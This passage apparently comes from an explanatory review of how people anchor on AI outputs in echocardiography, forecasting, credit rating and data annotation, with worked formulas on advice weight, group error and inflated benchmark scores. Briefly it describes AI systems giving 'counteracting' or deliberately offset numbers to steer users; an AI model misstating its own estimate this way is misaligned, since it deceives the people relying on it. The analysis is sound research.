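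Ten cardiologists produced the final readings without knowing whether AI or a sonographer had made the first tracing. When asked to guess, they were right for 32% of examinations, wrong for 24% and unsure about the rest. They changed the ejection fraction by more than 5 percentage points in 16.8% of the examinations that AI had traced first and 27.2% of those that a sonographer had. They moved it across 35%, a threshold for considering an implanted defibrillator, in 1.3% of the AI group and 3.1% of the sonographer group.

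Because the cardiologists could barely tell the AI's tracings from the sonographers', greater trust in AI probably doesn't explain the difference. The AI's tracings were probably better. The final readings in the AI group differed by an average of 6.3 points from the reading in the patient's original medical report, compared with 7.2 points in the sonographer group. The original reading wasn't necessarily correct, but the person who made it hadn't seen either of the trial's tracings.

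He and colleagues see evidence of anchoring in another comparison. The final readings differed from the first tracing by only 2.8 points in the AI group and 3.8 in the sonographer group, much less than they differed from the original reports. Anchoring may well have contributed, but the final reading was also an adjustment of the first and used the same tracing method, whereas the cardiologist behind the original report may have measured different heartbeats or judged the ejection fraction by eye. Leaving a tracing unchanged is also the quickest option, and cardiologists did so in 37% of examinations in the AI group and 31% in the sonographer group. The trial had no group in which cardiologists started without a tracing, so it can't show how close to the tracings their readings would have been anyway.

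The trial's data may nevertheless allow an altered-number test. An examination entered the trial only if a sonographer could trace the ventricle. If the researchers kept those tracings and also ran the AI on every examination, each one has two genuine first readings, and the cardiologist saw one of them at random. An analyst could select the examinations where the AI's reading was about 10 points above the sonographer's and compare the average final readings of the two groups. If the average was 6 points higher when cardiologists saw the AI's tracing, the pull would be 0.6. This test would show no cardiologist a false number, and it would isolate the effect of the first reading, which the comparison with the original reports does not.

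## Experiments with forecasts, valuations and credit ratings

A forecaster who sees an AI's number, such as a prediction of next month's sales, usually has nothing to check it against, whereas a clinician can look again at the image or the patient. The outcome may not be known for months, or the forecaster may see only an average score over many forecasts, so people learn slowly how much to rely on a system.

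In most experiments on forecasting, participants give an estimate before and after seeing the algorithm's forecast, as in the study of GPs' cancer risk estimates. In some, they are also paid for accuracy or get feedback between rounds. This procedure doesn't show how far the same people would have moved towards an uninformative number.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) comes closer to an altered-number test. Participants divide a pension among eleven products, see a portfolio recommended by a language model, and may then change their own. Some see a recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo, whose portfolios tend to be aggressive, and others see one from GPT-4o, whose portfolios tend to be conservative. Both recommendations are genuine, so the researchers can measure how much they influence participants without deceiving anyone. Some participants also read the model's reasons, which lets the researchers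 separate the effect of the numbers from that of the explanation. But the right portfolio depends on how much risk a person wants, so there is no ground truth for calculating a benchmark weight.

### Credit ratings and last year's score

Lee, Woo and colleagues, in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, had 257 business students in South Korea rate the credit of 30 anonymous companies on a 20-category scale. The students rated ten companies in each of three sessions over about two months. After each first rating they saw an AI's rating, and they could change their own only if they said they would accept the advice. At the end of each session they learned their total accuracy, but not their accuracy on each company. In the second experiment, 135 of the students also saw the company's previous-year score before making their first rating.

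Students accepted the advice for 36% of companies in the first experiment and 30% in the second. They may have accepted it less often in the second because they also anchored on last year's score. Relying less on the AI could also be sensible, because a company's credit rating seldom changes much in a year. A student who knows the old rating should make smaller errors without the AI, which lowers the benchmark weight for its advice.

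Students were more likely to accept the AI's advice when its rating was further from their own first rating, but those who accepted then moved a slightly smaller share of the way towards it. Each extra category of distance raised the chance of acceptance by about 7 percentage points without last year's score and by 5 points with it. Among students who accepted, each extra category reduced the share of the distance they moved by 0.2 percentage points without last year's score and by 1.4 points with it. Without last year's score, students were therefore 28 points more likely to accept at a distance of six categories than at two, while those who accepted moved only about 1 point less of the way.

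Lee and colleagues interpret the second effect as people sticking to their first estimates, but some of it may be a result of the rating scale. If ratings must be whole categories, a student one category away from the AI who decides to move toward it must adopt its rating, while a student six categories away can stop partway. The first effect also has an ordinary explanation, since a student who almost agrees with the AI has little reason to change anything.

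In Lee and colleagues' regressions, students who had seen last year's score held on to their first ratings more than the others did as the distance grew. This doesn't support the conclusion in their abstract that a second anchor makes people depend less on their first estimates.

The findings on experience also need careful interpretation. With each company rated, the distance between students' first ratings and the AI's shrank by 0.04 categories in the first experiment and grew by 0.08 in the second. Lee and colleagues infer that people come to think like the AI unless a second anchor interferes. But their regressions also include large separate terms for the sessions. If these terms represent the second and third sessions, and the count of companies continues from one session to the next, the average distance fell by about 1.1 categories between the first and third sessions without last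 year's score, and by about 2.0 with it. Most of the learning in the second experiment would then have happened between sessions, when students saw their results. For about half of the students, the AI also used people's first estimates to produce its advice, so some of the narrowing may have come from the AI's ratings moving toward the students'.

Students who moved further towards the AI's rating were more accurate. Moving all the way rather than not at all was associated with an improvement of 3.2 categories in the first experiment and 2.2 in the second. The AI was far from perfect, but it was more accurate than the students on average, so they probably gave it too little weight. Its root mean squared error was 2.5 categories. If its errors were normally distributed, the true rating would be within 2.5 categories of the AI's only about two-thirds of the time, not 99% of the time as Lee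 and colleagues write.

People may soon see several AI forecasts at once. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compares reliance on an enterprise AI, a personal AI and a human expert. In some rounds where the personal AI is available, the enterprise AI gives "counteracting advice", presumably to offset the other number. Suppose the personal AI is expected to show 40 and the user is expected to average the two numbers. The enterprise AI would then have to show 80 for the user to settle on 60. A user who treats 80 as an honest estimate will misjudge how much weight to give it.

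### The same number from an algorithm or a person

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) varied only the label on the advice they gave. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, who actually weighed 164 pounds. They then saw an estimate of 163 pounds and guessed again. Half were told that an algorithm had calculated the estimate from earlier participants' guesses, and half were told that it was the average of those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took the average.

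| Task | Weight of advice, labelled algorithm | Weight of advice, labelled people |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next week's chart position of songs | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attractive one stranger would find another | 0.38 | 0.26 |

In all three tasks, people moved further towards the number when they thought an algorithm had produced it. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the third experiment, and on average they expected the reverse. As in the trial with palliative care clinicians, the number alone can't explain the difference between labels. Comparing the labels doesn't show whether the remaining 0.21 to 0.30 is anchoring, sensible use of advice, or both.

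A later experiment with 671 people allows a comparison with the benchmark weight. Some participants saw a guess from one person picked at random from a pool of 314, and others saw an algorithm's estimate based on all 314. Someone with no reason to think herself better than the others should count her own guess as one among many. One other person's guess therefore deserves a weight of 1/2, and the average of 314 guesses deserves 314/315, or almost 1. Participants gave the single person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. (In one passage Logg and colleagues give the algorithm's weight as 0.66, which appears to be the shortfall from 1.)

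People underused both the algorithm and the person, but they underused the algorithm more. They could tell that the algorithm's number was better, yet they gave it only 0.10 more weight than the person's, when the difference should have been about 0.50.

Logg and colleagues gave the same four tasks to 301 online workers and to 70 American national security professionals, who forecast more often in their jobs. One question was whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, and the advice put the chance at 20%. The online workers gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's, while the professionals gave advice little weight under either label. When the advice carried the algorithm label, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online workers'. That comparison rests on only three events. For one of them, the advice put the chance of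 sanctions over a cyber attack at 12%, but the sanctions were imposed three days before the deadline, so ignoring the advice helped accuracy.

### Forecasts that people may adjust

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) provides the best-known evidence that people neglect good algorithms. In its first study, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a maths test and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model was available, and the researchers said that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

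When participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using their own, only 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. In a second study, with online workers, the figures were 47% and 71%, and 68% chose the model even when they could adjust each forecast by at most 2 percentiles. Even a little control seems to make people more willing to use a model's forecasts.

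When Logg and colleagues offered people a similar choice, 66% preferred an algorithm to their own estimate. A likely reason for the difference is that Dietvorst and colleagues told participants the model's average error, and 17.5 percentiles sounds like a lot to people who don't know that their own error is larger. In Dietvorst and colleagues' third study, participants who chose to rely on their own forecasts missed by 24.5 percentiles. The error was 18.2 percentiles for those who used the model alone, 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely, and 17.9 for those who could adjust it by at most 10 percentiles. These groups may have differed in skill because participants chose their own method, but people randomly offered limited adjustment also did better than people offered free adjustment.

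In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, one group saw the model's forecasts before making their own and could use them as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who hadn't seen the model's. Seeing the model's forecasts therefore reduced the average difference by about 56% (1 − 8.2 ÷ 18.7). The researchers suggest that the group who saw the forecasts anchored on them.

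To judge whether that is too much, we can estimate the benchmark roughly without knowing how human and model errors correlate, because the distance between the two forecasts already reflects the correlation. If *d* is the typical distance between them, the benchmark formula becomes:

*w*\* = 0.5 + (*s*<sub>h</sub>² − *s*<sub>a</sub>²) ÷ 2*d*²

The benchmark is about 0.9 if average errors are used in place of the spreads (24.5 for people, 18.2 for the model and 18.7 for the distance). People who chose to rely on themselves may have been unusually poor forecasters, but even if the typical person missed by only 20 percentiles, the benchmark would be 0.6. So these participants probably gave the model too little weight even when they saw its number first, and the apparent anchoring made them more accurate.

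Businesses also have to decide how far planners may adjust statistical sales forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2007 survey by Fildes and Goodwin of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom didn't use algorithms or gave them too little weight. They also cite several studies, dating back to the early 1980s, in which people's adjustments often made statistical forecasts worse. An exception is when the planner has information that the model lacks. If a supermarket is about to halve the price of a product and the model has no data on promotions, a large upward adjustment is right, and a 10% limit would prevent it. Research by Fildes, Goodwin and others suggests that large adjustments can sometimes improve accuracy in such cases. A company that limits adjustments should therefore allow exceptions when the planner can name the missing information.

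### Too little weight and too much from the same person

One person can make both the mistake seen in these results and the mistake seen in the experiments where arbitrary numbers swayed German lawyers, though the two may seem contradictory. Suppose a sales planner expects to sell 1,000 units, her forecasts have an error spread of 200 units, and she moves her forecast 30% of the way towards any number on her screen.

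Suppose a forecaster's own estimate for a product is 1,000, with an error spread of 200. On Monday the screen shows 1,400, from a good model with an error spread of 100 and errors unrelated to hers. The benchmark weight on the model's number is 200² ÷ (200² + 100²), or 0.8, so she should move to 1,320. She moves to 1,120, 200 units short. On Tuesday she again starts at 1,000 for a similar product and the screen again shows 1,400, but a fault has filled the field with a random number, and she has read a notice about the fault. The benchmark weight is now zero, so she should stay at 1,000. She moves to 1,120 again, and all 120 units of that shift are anchoring.

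| Number on the screen | She should answer | She answers | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 from a good model | 1,320 | 1,120 | 200 too little movement |
| 1,400 at random | 1,000 | 1,120 | 120 too much movement |

Her weight of 0.3 would look like resistance to algorithms in an experiment that used only good forecasts, and like a susceptibility to anchoring in one that used only random numbers. Telling her to be more sceptical would reduce her error on Tuesday but increase it on Monday, when it is already typically 143 units and could be 89. She needs to learn to treat the two numbers differently. Logg and colleagues' participants gave only slightly different weights to one guess and to 314, which suggests that many people have the same problem in a milder form.

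### Forecasters with a good and a poor assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave people a chatbot instead of a single number. In November 2023, 991 participants forecast six end-of-year figures, such as the closing value of an American transport share index and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea. One group had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to follow the practices of very successful forecasters. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had a weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

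When asked the questions directly, the poor assistant overestimated every answer, by between 13% and 471%, while the good assistant's errors ranged from 4% to 55%. Yet both groups were more accurate than the control group. Their average errors were 24% lower with the good assistant and 28% lower with the poor one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The poor assistant did so well largely because of one question, which asked for the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many people seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead. The true answer was far larger than that price, so an assistant that inflated its numbers pushed people in the right direction. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues chose to exclude the question after seeing the data, so this result is weaker evidence than their planned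 analysis.

Even a 29% improvement is surprising for an assistant designed to mislead. The most likely explanation is that many people didn't know the right order of magnitude. Someone who would guess that 500 commercial flights will be in operation worldwide gets much closer to the truth by using a figure that is 46% too high. But the group with the misleading assistant had a larger average error than the control group on the dollar-rouble exchange rate, which people can look up.

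The experiment can't measure anchoring directly. Participants made no first estimate, and each had a separate conversation, so they didn't all see the same number. The control group also had a chatbot, and Schoenegger and colleagues say they can't rule out that people would have done better without one.

### What a shared number does to a group

Organisations often average many people's forecasts, because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. If everyone has seen the same AI number, part of each person's error is the same and can't cancel.

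Suppose *n* forecasters each have errors with a spread of *s*, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is:

variance of the average = *s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

The variance of the average of *n* estimates is *s*² ÷ *n* if their errors are uncorrelated and each has variance *s*², so it shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If every pair of errors has a positive correlation *r*, the variance does not fall below *rs*², however large the group is.

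In a hypothetical group of 20 forecasters, individual errors have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and a correlation of 0.2 with one another. The variance of the group's average is 225 × (1 + 19 × 0.2) ÷ 20, or 54, so its typical error is 7.3 points. All 20 then see the same AI forecast, whose errors also have a standard deviation of 15 points but are unrelated to theirs. The benchmark weight is 0.5, and each forecaster moves exactly halfway towards the AI's forecast.

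Each person's error variance falls from 225 to 112.5, and the typical individual error falls from 15 to 10.6 points. But everyone's answer now includes half of the AI's error, which raises the correlation between forecasters' errors from 0.2 to 0.6. The variance of the average is 112.5 × (1 + 19 × 0.6) ÷ 20, or about 70, and the group's typical error rises to 8.4 points.

| Weight each forecaster gives the AI | Typical individual error | Typical error of the average of 20 |
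|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 (best for an individual) | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| 0.19 (best for the group) | 12.4 | 6.6 |

Each forecaster in this example is unbiased and uses the AI as well as an individual can, but the group's forecast gets worse because it counts the AI's forecast twenty times. Anchoring makes the group's forecast even worse by further raising the weight given to the AI. A sufficiently accurate AI would still help the group. If the AI's spread were 5 points and everyone gave it the individual benchmark weight of 0.9, the group's error would fall to about 4.6 points.

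Schoenegger and colleagues looked for such an effect and found no consistent one. Across all six questions, their group-level error score was lowest for the group with the poor assistant (0.41, against 0.55 for the control group). Without the Bitcoin question, that group's score was the highest (0.28, against 0.15 for the control group), even though its average member was more accurate than the control group's. This matches the pattern in the table, where individuals improve and the group gets worse. But it may not be good evidence, because their description doesn't make clear whether the score is the error of the median forecast or the median of individual errors, and only the first measures the group.

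Consulting different AI systems may restore little of the lost independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, averaging three equally accurate models with that correlation reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were uncorrelated.

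The contrast with humans may be exaggerated. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster has a large error in the same direction, so chance alone makes errors correlate. The human range is comparable only if it was calculated the same way.

Spiro also tested whether the models had influenced Metaculus forecasters, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Community forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but after allowing for movement towards the actual outcome, the remaining effect was 0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after the start of February 2023.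 Few forecasters can have been consulting chatbots regularly by then, and the three models it used did not yet exist, so the result is very weak evidence about forecasting sites today.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes prompts meant to make a model's errors offset human ones, for example by telling it to predict whether people's forecasts will be too high or too low and to adjust in the opposite direction. If people will probably say 70% and the truth is probably nearer 60%, the model might answer 50%. This could work well if a computer averages the two forecasts, but it would work badly if people saw the 50% and adopted it, because the model's error would then replace theirs instead of offsetting it.

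A simpler remedy is to collect everyone's forecast before showing the AI's, then add the AI's forecast to the average once, with its own weight. In the example of 20 forecasters, giving the AI a weight of 0.19 reduces the group's error to 6.6 points, and nobody has to resist anchoring on the AI's number.

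## Experiments with suggested labels in data annotation

Most machine-learning datasets consist of examples that people have labelled, such as comments marked as hateful or harmless. Labelling from scratch is slow, so many projects use pre-annotation, in which a model proposes each label and a person corrects it. Developers then use the corrected labels to train new models and as a gold standard, the reference answers for scoring models. If annotators' answers shift toward the suggested labels, some of the model's mistakes end up in the gold standard used to judge it.

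Pre-annotation, in which people correct a program's labels, is much older than language models. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) traces it to a 1993 test during the building of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically annotated English. Annotators agreed on 92.8% of parts of speech when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected the program's labels. Correcting was also much faster. Similar projects in German, French and Arabic adopted the method.

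### Why a category can act as an anchor

When categories have no order, as with "noun" and "verb", an annotator can only accept the suggested label or replace it. She can't settle on something in between, as a clinician can when her own numerical estimate differs from the AI's. Anchoring therefore affects how many answers change rather than how far each one moves.

Explanations based on adjusting along a scale don't apply to unordered categories, but others do. A suggested label may bring to mind evidence that fits it. It also hints at the right answer, and accepting it usually takes less effort than replacing it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) borrows a framework from survey research on people who check codes that someone else has assigned. The framework predicts that checkers will save effort, rely on shortcuts, favour sources they like and expect a system to follow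 some logic even when it errs. Habit may also contribute. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) attributes annotators' bias towards confirming a proposed class partly to the rhythm they settle into because clear cases outnumber ambiguous ones.

### Measuring the pull of a label

Suppose that half of annotators working alone would call a comment "hateful". Now a model suggests "hateful", and annotators adopt the suggestion outright in a share *p* of cases and otherwise answer as they would have done alone. If *u* is the unaided share, the share who choose the suggested label is:

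share with suggestion = *p* + (1 − *p*)*u*

With *p* = 0.4 and *u* = 0.5, the share answering "hateful" rises from 50% to 70%. If the suggested label had been "harmless", 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, would have answered "hateful". The gap between 70% and 30% equals *p*, whatever the unaided share is. Showing different suggestions to two random groups therefore applies the altered-number test to categories.

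Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, found that real annotators behave much like this. The chance that annotators accepted a proposed class rose almost linearly with how often they chose that class without seeing it proposed. Their "offset" corresponds to *p*. At zero the proposal has no influence, and at one annotators always accept it.

| Images | Chose the class unaided | Chose it when proposed | Offset |
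|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 73.8% | 78.6% | 0.10 |
| Turkey | 73.3% | 78.0% | 0.22 |
| MiceBone | 73.2% | 85.0% | 0.36 |
| Plankton | 86.2% | 91.9% | 0.58 |

The plankton images have by far the largest offset, but the share of labels matching the proposed class rose by only 5.7 percentage points. Annotators would have chosen that class 86% of the time anyway, which left little room for an increase. When most suggestions match what people would have chosen, a strong influence can therefore produce only a small change in the labels.

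If we know *p*, we can estimate the unaided share by inverting the formula: (observed share − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*). Such a correction, combined with some smoothing, removed 20% to 65% of the shift in Schmarje and colleagues' four datasets, but it can also overshoot. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* uses the same method but skips the correction when many annotators have rejected the proposal.

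### Suggestions that are wrong on purpose

Another measure is how often people accept suggestions the researchers know are wrong. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers prepared every suggestion themselves. They called accepting a wrong figure "undercorrection" and rejecting a right one "overcorrection".

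Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category of emissions, but only 31% of figures that broke the task's definitions. It is unclear how many of the other 69% were missed because of the suggestion, since no group extracted the figures unaided, and people who misunderstood the definitions might have picked the same wrong number on their own. Misunderstanding certainly played some part. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical rule about electricity emissions, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly. The others rejected it, so anchoring on the suggestion can't explain their mistake.

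Some workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others, which the study's abstract describes as a cognitive shortcut that harms the collaboration. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for other factors. There was also no clear difference from offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers or from making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong.

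Workers with favourable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. However, four of the seven suggestions that counted towards accuracy were wrong, so a general readiness to reject suggestions improved accuracy. For example, a sceptic who misjudged 30% of suggestions, whether right or wrong, would be 70% accurate in this experiment, while an enthusiast who accepted 40% of wrong suggestions and rejected 20% of right ones would be 69% accurate. With a model that is right nine times out of ten, the sceptic would still be 70% accurate but the enthusiast would be 78% accurate, so the finding is a poor basis for recruiting only sceptics.

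### Two parsers and the same sentences

Berzak and colleagues came closest to an altered-number test, but they used genuine suggestions. Five students with months of experience in grammatical annotation worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English, marking each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two. For each sentence, the researchers randomly chose one student to annotate from scratch and another to correct the result. Two more students each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that performs the same analysis. None of the students correcting an annotation knew whether it came from a person or a program.

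This produced three sets of reference answers for the same sentences. The table gives the percentage of words for which each parser got both the dependency and the relation right, measured against each set.

| Reference answers | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human annotation | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers score equally well against the human-based answers, but each beats the other on answers derived from its own output, by an average of 3.9 points. This advantage comes entirely from the 12.7% of words on which the parsers disagreed, because both score the same on the rest. Dividing 3.9 by 12.7 gives 0.31, so on disputed words, seeing one parser's answer instead of the other's made the student about 31 percentage points more likely to choose it.

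Trust in AI can't explain this, since the students didn't know where the labels came from. To find out whether the influence was harmful, the fifth student compared the answers without knowing their sources. When a student had approved an answer that only one parser gave and the human-based annotation disagreed, the fifth student preferred the human-based answer about 80% of the time for dependencies and relations. This is good evidence of undue influence, because the figure would have been below 50% if the approvals had been fixing human mistakes.

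Approving a parser's answer did much less damage when both parsers had given it. In these cases, the judge preferred the human-based version 58% of the time for dependencies and 52% for relations. Berzak and colleagues therefore propose that people review parser output only for words on which several parsers agree, and annotate the rest from scratch.

### Policy experts with topic labels from GPT-4

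Choosing the topics of an interview leaves far more to judgment than grammatical annotation, which has detailed rules, so suggestions can influence which categories annotators create. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four experts analysed interviews about AI policy in India. Two drew up a list of topics with GPT-4's list in front of them, and two worked without it. The pair with suggestions mostly grouped or deleted the model's topics and seldom added new ones. They ended with 12 topics, while the unaided pair had 27.

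All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4 had completely missed five of these, including policing and surveillance, which the experts firmly defended during the discussion. Each group had only two people, so individual style could explain much of the difference in length between the lists. But the pair who started from the model's list had little to prompt them to look for topics it had missed.

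In the next stage, each expert assigned the agreed topics to one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and to another without them. Choi and colleagues measured agreement with the model by Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Average kappa was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. It rose for every expert, but by very different amounts, from 0.60 to 0.62 for one and from 0.29 to 0.84 for another. The reported p-value is extremely small because the test treats 176 paragraphs in each condition as separate observations, although they came from only four people. The gain in speed is similarly uncertain. The average for three experts rose from 96 to 225 words a minute, but one of them went from 87 to 330 and another from 110 to 130.

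The suggestions very probably changed the experts' labels, but comparing those labels with the model's own answers can't show whether the labels became worse.

### Crowdworkers and community conversations

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a much larger, preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. Crowdworkers labelled quotes from recorded small-group conversations, 200 from New York about vaccine decisions during the pandemic and 200 from Boston about problems in marginalised communities. Community workers had written the lists of labels, which included "vaccine hesitancy: mistrust or skepticism" and "housing affordability". Five people labelled each quote in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

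A control group saw no suggestions. In New York, three other groups saw GPT-4's labels, one as "suggested tags" below the quote, one as "suggested tags from AI", and one already highlighted in the form. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with labels from the open model Llama 3.1 70B, and again with GPT-4's labels on the Boston quotes.

Suggestions didn't make people faster. Annotators in New York spent 54 seconds on a quote without suggestions, between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, and 91 seconds with Llama's. Part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which only the assisted groups had to answer, so the experiment doesn't show that suggestions slow people down. Assisted annotators felt more confident and thought they understood the task and the community better, but their performance on questions designed to check understanding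 didn't change significantly. Those questions used quotes on which almost everyone had agreed, so they would detect only a serious lapse.

The crowd's majority decisions included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed for the New York quotes when annotators saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did, depending on the display. Telling annotators that the tags came from an AI evidently did little to reduce this effect. Highlighting the labels in advance had a clearer effect on unanimity, with all five annotators accepting 38% of the proposed labels, compared with 8% in the control group. Llama's suggestions had a weaker effect, with an overlap of 65%.

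A majority vote can make the influence of a suggested label look stronger than it is for one annotator. Suppose each of five annotators, working alone, would apply a certain label with probability 0.4. At least three of them will then choose it 32% of the time. If the model suggests the label, and each annotator adopts the suggestion outright in 40% of cases and otherwise decides as before, the individual probability rises to 0.64 and the majority chooses the label 75% of the time. Voting amplifies this influence because all the annotators share it, even though voting removes mistakes they make independently.

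The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the conversations. The unaided crowd found four New York quotes in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, making this the rarest of the personal motives. With GPT-4's text suggestions, the count was 19, and the motive tied for second most common. A health department might decide to publish more statistics based on the assisted labels, but the unaided labels give little reason to do so.

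### Scoring a model against labels it suggested

Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels as reference answers for the models. They scored each model with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that the reference answers also contain) and recall (the share of the reference labels that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 New York labels was 0.47 when scored against the unaided crowd's answers and 0.79 when scored against the answers of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The largest increase was for quotes about health education and support, where GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Each model's own labels were the same in both comparisons.

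For the label for basing decisions on data, for example, the published scores and counts are consistent with GPT-4 having suggested it for 18 quotes, including all four that the unaided crowd chose. Measured against the unaided crowd's labels, GPT-4's precision would then be 4 ÷ 18, or 0.22, its recall 1 and its F1 0.36. The assisted crowd applied the label to 19 quotes, 15 of which GPT-4 had suggested. Measured against those labels, GPT-4's precision rises to 0.83, its recall falls to 0.79 and its F1 rises to 0.81.

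The problem is easiest to analyse with plain agreement. Let *q* be the share of cases in which an unaided annotator would give the same label as the model. Annotators who see the suggestion adopt it outright in a share *p* of cases, and those cases always count as agreement. In the remaining share, 1 − *p*, they answer as they would have done alone and agree with the model at the old rate *q*. Measured agreement is therefore:

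measured agreement = *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*

With *q* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.4, this is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.76. The model appears to have improved by 16 points, although it has not changed.

The inflation is *p*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the adoption rate and *q* is the model's true agreement, so it is greatest for the worst models. At an adoption rate of 0.4, a model with a true agreement of 0.3 would score 0.58, and one with 0.9 would score 0.94.

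Anchoring on suggested labels also distorts comparisons with models that made no suggestions. Suppose model A agrees with unaided annotators 60% of the time, model B agrees with them 70% of the time, and the two models agree with each other 70% of the time. If annotators copy A's suggestions on 40% of items and label the rest as they would unaided, A's measured agreement is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.76, and B's is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.70. A scores higher even though it agrees with unaided annotators less often than B does.

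Berzak's parser scores fit this account closely. Turbo's rise from 82.3 to 89.2 on its own corrected output implies that *p* was 0.39. The formula then predicts that the RBG parser would score 84.1 on the same answers, and it scored 84.9. Building a test set from a rival model's suggestions is therefore only a partial remedy, because models share many answers. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (an average F1 of 0.62) than either did with the unaided crowd.

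The derivation assumes that people adopt right and wrong suggestions equally often. If they adopt mostly right ones, part of the increase comes from better reference answers. To measure that part, a project needs unaided labels for a random sample of the same items, and someone to judge the differences without knowing which labels were made with suggestions.

### Tasks without one right label

Many subjective tasks have no correct answer for such a judge to find. Two people who disagree about whether a joke is offensive may both have understood it, and their disagreement may be what a researcher wants to record. Researchers then have to compare the whole distributions of answers given with and without suggestions, because accuracy is the wrong measure.

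Suppose unaided annotators call a comment "hateful" 50% of the time, "offensive" 30% and "neither" 20%. The model suggests "hateful", and people adopt the suggestion in 40% of cases. The new shares are 70%, 18% and 12%. Half the sum of the absolute changes is (20 + 12 + 8) ÷ 2, or 20 percentage points, which means a fifth of all answers changed category. A dataset that keeps only the most common label would show no effect, because that label is "hateful" both times. But anyone using the full distribution would conclude that the comment is much less contentious than it is. Schmarje and colleagues therefore treat the spread of many unaided answers as the ground truth for ambiguous images.

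How much influence a suggestion should have depends on what the labels are for. If a project wants to know how a population sees a comment, each person's independent reaction is the data, and the model's opinion should get essentially no weight. Schroeder and colleagues' task differed in part because annotators were applying categories that community workers had defined. A novice might reasonably learn from a suggestion how to apply an unfamiliar category, if the model understands it as the community workers did. The very low unaided scores for some labels suggest that GPT-4 often didn't share that understanding, or that the crowd didn't.

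### Why agreement between annotators can mislead

Many projects check for bias by testing whether annotators agree with each other more when they see suggestions. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), which introduces a dataset of hateful posts combining text and images, reports a kappa of 0.59 with model-generated hints and 0.57 on 500 other posts without them. It concludes that the hints had negligible influence.

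That conclusion doesn't follow. If two annotators' unaided agreement is *r* and each independently adopts the model's label in a share *p* of cases, their agreement becomes:

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − *p*)²*r*

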